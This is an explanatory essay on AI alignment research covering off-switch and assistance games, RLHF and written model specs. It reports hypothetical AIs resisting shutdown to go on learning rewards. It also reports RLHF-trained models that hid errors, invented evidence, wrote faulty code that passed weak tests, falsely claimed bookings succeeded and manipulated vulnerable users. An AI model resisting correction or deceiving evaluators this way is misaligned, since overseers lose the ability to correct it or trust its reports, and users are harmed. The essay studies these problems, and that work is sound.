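In the earlier example of an action worth +10 or −10, suppose the assistant has studied the human until it is 95% sure that the action is good. Acting is now worth 9, and deferring to a human who errs with probability e is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the assistant defers only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. A human who errs 10% of the time could have stopped the assistant before it learned this much, but no longer can.

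Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an online article, develops this into an objection associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its example, an AI considers three reward functions equally likely. The AI starts pursuing the first, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the right one must be the second or the third.

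Suppose the AI would score 100 by pursuing the right function and 0 by pursuing the wrong one, while the humans would score 60 without its help. If the AI had to guess, it would score 50 on average, so it should accept shutdown. But it could instead avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which function is right, and then score close to 100. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown from the beginning.

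Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed this gap. In their game, the assistant learns only from the human's decision about the off switch. They acknowledge that an assistant with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

One attempted fix is to make the AI believe that it can't learn any more by watching humans. According to Arbital, this removes its reason to defer to them. The AI accepts shutdown only because it thinks the humans' behavior follows the right reward function, and if their behavior does follow it, the AI can learn by watching them.

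Whether the resistance is harmful depends on what the AI ends up believing. If its prior gave the true reward function some probability, and the evidence leads it to that function, it may be right that humans would be worse off if they switched it off. If its prior excluded the true function, it may become confident in a wrong one and still resist being switched off. An AI that is uncertain about rewards therefore still needs a learning method that finds the right values given enough evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows how hard that is, since even complete knowledge of a person's behavior doesn't determine what they want. An off switch is most useful when the learning method has failed, which is also when this argument for deference is weakest. This problem matters less if the AI still has a lot to learn, or if researchers can improve its model of people as quickly as its abilities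 grow.

Russell and Yudkowsky debated the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post whose example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. Russell replied that this could happen only if the designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He added that continuing to observe is an action, and that the AI should ask about that too unless observing is certain to be harmless. If the prior excluded the true reward function but included one that was 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone.

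Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write would lead an AI to values far from human ones, and that maximizing those values would destroy everything people care about. Even a perfect rule, which would produce an AI that nobody needed to switch off, wouldn't make the AI let people fix a mistake in the rule.

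Astral Codex Ten says the central question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Neither side establishes its answer in the exchange. Yudkowsky asserts that every known rule would fail catastrophically but doesn't prove it. Russell's 99.9% figure depends on the learned reward function being close to the true one in its consequences, and Skalse and Abate's work on discount rates shows that nearly correct assumptions don't guarantee this.

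### A switch that works when the assistant is wrong

A single programming error can remove the incentive to defer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action earns a reward of 1, and a risky one earns 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. An assistant with this error calculates that the risky action earns either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing it learns about θ can make it choose the safe action.

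The sign error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the expected value by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the human does. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the assistant can decide whether to obey it. Carey chose these numbers to illustrate the problem, not to estimate how common such errors are.

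Testing the assistant first may not reveal the fault. Carey considers an earlier proposal in which the assistant obeys for a trial period and keeps obeying afterwards if its model predicted the human's orders badly. But if the assistant can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action, its predictions will look perfect, and it may choose the bad action every time once the trial ends.

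Carey then makes obedience to the off switch automatic. The human can order the safe action and press the switch if the assistant does something else, which raises the expected value to 0.9. This works until the assistant finds a way to avoid the situation in which the switch is available. A large reward for shutting down would make even a correctly programmed assistant shut down immediately. A reward that exactly equals what the assistant would otherwise have earned leaves it indifferent to shutting down, so even a trivial benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts, would make it avoid the switch.

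Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that overrides the assistant even when the assistant's prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. The assistant would also need a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to damage or avoid it. Carey thinks an assistance game could probably accommodate such a system, but does not design one.

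## Learning from human feedback, and assistance games at scale

Developers train most of today's AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), not assistance games. People compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The method suits tasks that people can judge but not perform. Few people could demonstrate a backflip by controlling a robot, or write a reward function that describes one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot such behaviors with about an hour of human feedback each. Evaluators watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow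 instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that evaluators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### From comparisons to a trained model

To get a starting model, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write good responses to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking gave a comparison for every pair in the set.

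The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, r. It turns two of these numbers into a prediction about which response an evaluator will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) ÷ (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

This is the noisy-choice rule for two options, with β = 1. When two responses differ in reward by 1, the rule predicts that evaluators will prefer the higher-reward one 73% of the time, as in the tea and coffee example.

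Developers fit the reward model by penalizing it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the response the evaluator chose. If it gave response A a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31 when the evaluator picks A and 1.31 when the evaluator picks B. The average penalty is lowest when the predictions match how often evaluators choose each response. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is obviously better.

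In the last step, the main model tries out responses and adjusts itself to increase this score:

score = r − λ × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the starting model)

The second term penalizes drift, and λ (usually written β in papers) sets its weight. Without the penalty, training can push the model toward unusual responses that the reward model overrates.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the known solution, in which the best policy makes each response's probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/λ). Suppose the starting model chooses between two responses and gives the one whose reward is higher by 1 only 1% of the time. Training raises that to 2.7% with λ = 1, and to more than 99% with λ = 0.1. A small λ therefore lets the reward model override the starting model almost completely,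 including where the reward model is wrong.

### How RLHF departs from the 2015 idea

The 2015 research priorities described a system that learns from how people act, whereas RLHF mostly learns from what evaluators think of a model's outputs. Those evaluators often aren't the users, so they have to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with "human values" in general.

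Judgments have an advantage over everyday behavior because developers can choose what people compare. If evaluators see everything that happened and follow the noisy-choice rule, enough comparisons determine the total reward of every possible course of events, apart from a constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from this earlier result. Developers still need assumptions about people, because the reward model will learn to reward flattery if evaluators reliably prefer it to accuracy.

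Christiano and colleagues noted that their method could count as an assistance game in which the human can only state preferences. But standard RLHF drops the assistant's uncertainty about what the human wants. The reward model outputs one number with no measure of confidence, and the main model learns to produce responses that score well. Training also usually rewards one response at a time, and *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this discourages clarifying questions. An RLHF-trained model may still ask questions or accept correction if evaluators liked such responses, but it would do so out of trained habit, without the incentive that uncertainty provides in the off-switch game.

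### When evaluators are misled

Lang and colleagues studied evaluators who see only part of what happened. In their example, an assistant installing software can hide error messages. An evaluator who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failed installation.

Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched computer is worth 0. An optimistic evaluator who sees no error might put the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, and so value the result at −1. Hiding the error raises the failure's apparent value by 4, and with β = 1 the evaluator will prefer the hidden failure to the visible one 98% of the time. The reward model learns this preference, so the main model learns to hide errors.

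Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF on partial observations produces a suboptimal policy, the policy must make its results look better than they are, give up some true reward to make a good impression (for example, by filling the screen with needless logs), or both. Correctly modeling what evaluators can see sometimes avoids these problems, but in other cases even unlimited feedback leaves the true reward undetermined.

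Models can also mislead real people who have the evidence but little time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to check a program. RLHF increased how often people approved the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely improved its correctness. With one reward model, people accepted 65% of wrong answers about the texts, up from 41% before RLHF. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points.

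The trained models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. The programming result partly reflects the training setup, which rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. Wen and colleagues chose that reward because their evaluators also relied mostly on a few simple tests. The models were small and the evaluators were hurried, so the effect may differ in size in other settings, but the researchers had not set out to train a deceptive model.

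Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The models learned to respond to a failed booking tool by claiming that the booking had worked or by talking the user out of the trip. In simulated therapy conversations, they learned to encourage harmful behavior in users who would reward them for doing so, even when only 2% of users would. Because the models treated the other users normally, an average over all users could easily miss this behavior.

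Vulnerable users were fairly easy to spot in the simulation because their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real users may give fewer clues. Still, removing problematic conversations from the training data did not reliably solve the problem and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

### When evaluators disagree

A reward model also has to combine the judgments of people who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather read about something else.

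Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when a chatbot mentions a grant, and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it to everyone then gains 1.2 units per user on average. But a comparison records only which response someone prefers, not how much it matters to them. Since 80% of comparisons favor leaving the grant out, the reward model scores that response higher by about 1.4, and RLHF trains the chatbot to stop mentioning the grant.

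Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two options and every pair is equally likely to be compared, the reward model ranks options by their average chance of winning a comparison. This voting rule, called the Borda count, gives evaluators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone whose favorite has one strong rival can help the favorite by always voting against the rival, even when they think the other option is worse.

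Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. They tested it on data that combined ratings for helpfulness and for avoiding harm, and it detected where the two conflicted. Penalizing responses with uncertain scores also made the model much less likely to favor "jailbroken" responses, which a chatbot gives when a user has tricked it into ignoring its safeguards.

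Hahami and colleagues derive how large such a penalty should be. If the uncertainty about a reward follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the same λ governs both drift and caution, the cautious reward is:

μ − σ² ÷ (2λ)

With λ = 1, a response with mean 5 and variance 4 gets a reward of 3, while one with mean 4 and variance 1 gets 3.5, so training favors the safer response. This is a theoretical result, and it helps only if the variance is large where the reward model is likely to be wrong. It also doesn't help the assistant find out what a particular user wants, which requires the assistant itself to be uncertain.

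### AssistanceZero

In assistance games, the assistant is uncertain about the human's goal, but until recently researchers had solved only tiny games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400. In it, a human and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Only the human can see the plan for the house. The pair gains 1 point for each correct change to a block and loses 1 for each incorrect change.

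A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly at this. Early in training, the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were usually wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. One part of its neural network estimates which type of block belongs at each location, revising the estimate as the human builds, and another part predicts the human's next action. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses these predictions to simulate different sequences of actions and choose a good one.

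The assistant needs to train with a simulated human that behaves like a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player assisted. Real people finished about 80% of a house in ten minutes. Simulated humans that only maximized reward finished at least 99%, while one that only imitated the recordings finished 41% because its small errors accumulated. The researchers used a version that combined imitation with planning, which finished 75%.

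| Assistant | Simulated human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rating from real participants (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained by imitation | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than without help. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the others.

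The imitation-trained assistant is a weak baseline. Its developers pretrained it on 10,000 simulated sessions, but it could learn how to assist only from the nine sessions with an expert. Laidlaw and colleagues did not run full RLHF, because evaluators would struggle to judge whether a single step left was better than a step up. So the experiment shows that a large assistance game can be solved, but not that the resulting assistant beats one trained with RLHF. Progress on a house plan is also much easier to score than progress on most of what people want, because the training program can check every block against the plan.

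### What efficient learning can guarantee

AssistanceZero works well in one game but has no guarantee of working in others. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee for a simpler kind of game, played over many rounds. In each round, the human acts on a preference, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Given enough rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

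The assistant's policy works like a menu, with one response for each action the human might take. The human picks the item that best fits their preference. Adding a good item helps less when the menu already has others like it, and the algorithm uses this to find a good menu without checking every possible one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible value in every such game, unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant may do much better in a particular game.

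The guarantee holds only if the human also follows a prescribed algorithm. Preferences can change between rounds, but not in response to the assistant's actions, which excludes the kind of influence that Williams and colleagues observed. The computing time also grows with the number of possible preferences, so the method would be unusable for 10^400 house plans.

Most importantly, the assistant sees the reward after each round. In everyday use, a person would have to report how well the assistant did, and could be misled just as RLHF evaluators can.

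### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues only sketched how to extend their method to language models. Messages would be the actions, and the hidden goal would be a written task description. One language model would play the user, and another, which could see the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the simulated user unless it also fooled the judge.

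*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has since applied an assistance game to language models without further training. The assistant lists several things the user might mean and weighs how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time. A question has no value if every likely answer would lead to the same action, even if it would reveal a lot about the user.

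In simulated cooking tasks, where simulated users had hidden preferences such as using non-dairy milk, this assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, also with simulated users, the assistant asked fewer questions when users could easily correct it afterwards.

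An assistant trained with simulated users can learn behavior that real people would soon find tiresome. In an early experiment for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user was so cooperative that the assistant learned to keep asking whether there was anything else it should know.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how the choice of simulated user affects how well an assistant does with real people. Their training setup resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' sketch, in that the judge sees the user's goal but the assistant doesn't. In a study with 283 participants, an assistant trained with a language model playing the user did no better than the untrained one, winning 51% of comparisons. When the researchers first fitted the simulated user to real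 conversations, the assistant won 58%. As in Minecraft, the assistant learned more when the simulated human was based on records of real people.

It is less clear who should supply the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that assistants did better when rewarded by the simulated user than by a separate judge. But performance was measured with checklists of task requirements, which may not reveal whether an assistant has learned to please the simulated user dishonestly.

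### Putting values in writing

Leading AI companies also write down how they want their models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of it. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed style guidance, because more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

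This is partly a return to specifying values by hand. According to the 2015 document, that might be impractical, in part because machines may lack people's background values. But a language model has learned a great deal about those values from human writing, so a written principle can leave out more than a reward function could.

A model can understand a principle and still not act on it, as Soares warned, so the result depends heavily on how well training generalizes. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained the company's older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehavior to about zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test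 improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

However, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Explaining to a model the reasons for good behavior seems to generalize better than training it on examples, but a near-perfect score on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.
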